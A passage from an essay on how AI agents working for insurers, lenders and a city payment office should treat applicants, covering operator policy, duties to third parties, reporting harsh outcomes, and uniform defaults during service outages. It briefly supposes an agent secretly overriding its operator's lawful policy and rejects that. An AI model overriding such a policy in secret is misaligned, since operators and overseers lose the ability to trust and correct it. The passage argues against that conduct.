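### What an insurer's or lender's agent owes the applicant

An insurer paying for an agent can reasonably expect it to protect the insurer's money. The insurer would dismiss a claims clerk who approved excluded treatments out of sympathy, and it wouldn't keep an agent that did the same. The agent should therefore apply the operator's lawful policy, even where a different policy would do less harm overall. If a lender requires an 86% chance of repayment, its agent should refuse an applicant with an 80% chance.

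But the operator also has duties to the applicant. An insurer has sold its customers cover, so an agent that refuses valid claims to save money breaks the insurer's promises. AI developers also limit what operators can ask for. OpenAI tells its models to obey the businesses that build products with them, except where an instruction falls into certain harmful categories. Anthropic expects Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Applicants are often third parties, so the agent should consider their interests even though it doesn't take orders from them.

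If an insurer tells its agent to request documents the insurer already has so that a deadline will pass, the agent should decline. Policies that are harsh but lawful are harder cases. The agent should follow them, give applicants the real reason for a refusal, and report to the operator how many people with valid requests it seems to be refusing under the policy. If the operator ignores the report, changing the policy is a job for regulators or legislators, because an agent that secretly overrode it would be harder to trust with anything else.

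### Equal treatment

If an agent chose a default separately for each request, two people with the same documents could get different answers on the same night. A small difference in wording might decide which of them got paid, and neither could explain the difference to an appeal body. The agent should therefore choose one default for each failure and apply it to everyone the failure affects. In the city's first outage, all 1,000 applicants would get a provisional grant. If the agent later changed the default, the new one would apply only to new requests.

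A uniform rule is less accurate than one that considers payment history. Suppose that 500 of the applicants have been paid before and that 99% of their requests are valid, compared with 81% for the other 500. Granting the first group's requests outright and the second group's provisionally would cost 26,500 instead of 30,000, because the city would avoid 500 checks that would rarely find an invalid request. The city can write this distinction into its rule in advance, so that it treats everyone with the same payment history the same way.

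Predictable defaults also help thieves, as the second outage showed. Keeping the default secret would be a poor solution because honest applicants need to know whether to expect the money, and repeated outages would reveal the default anyway. The city could publish the rule and limit each person to one capped payment per outage, using an identity check that works without the document service.
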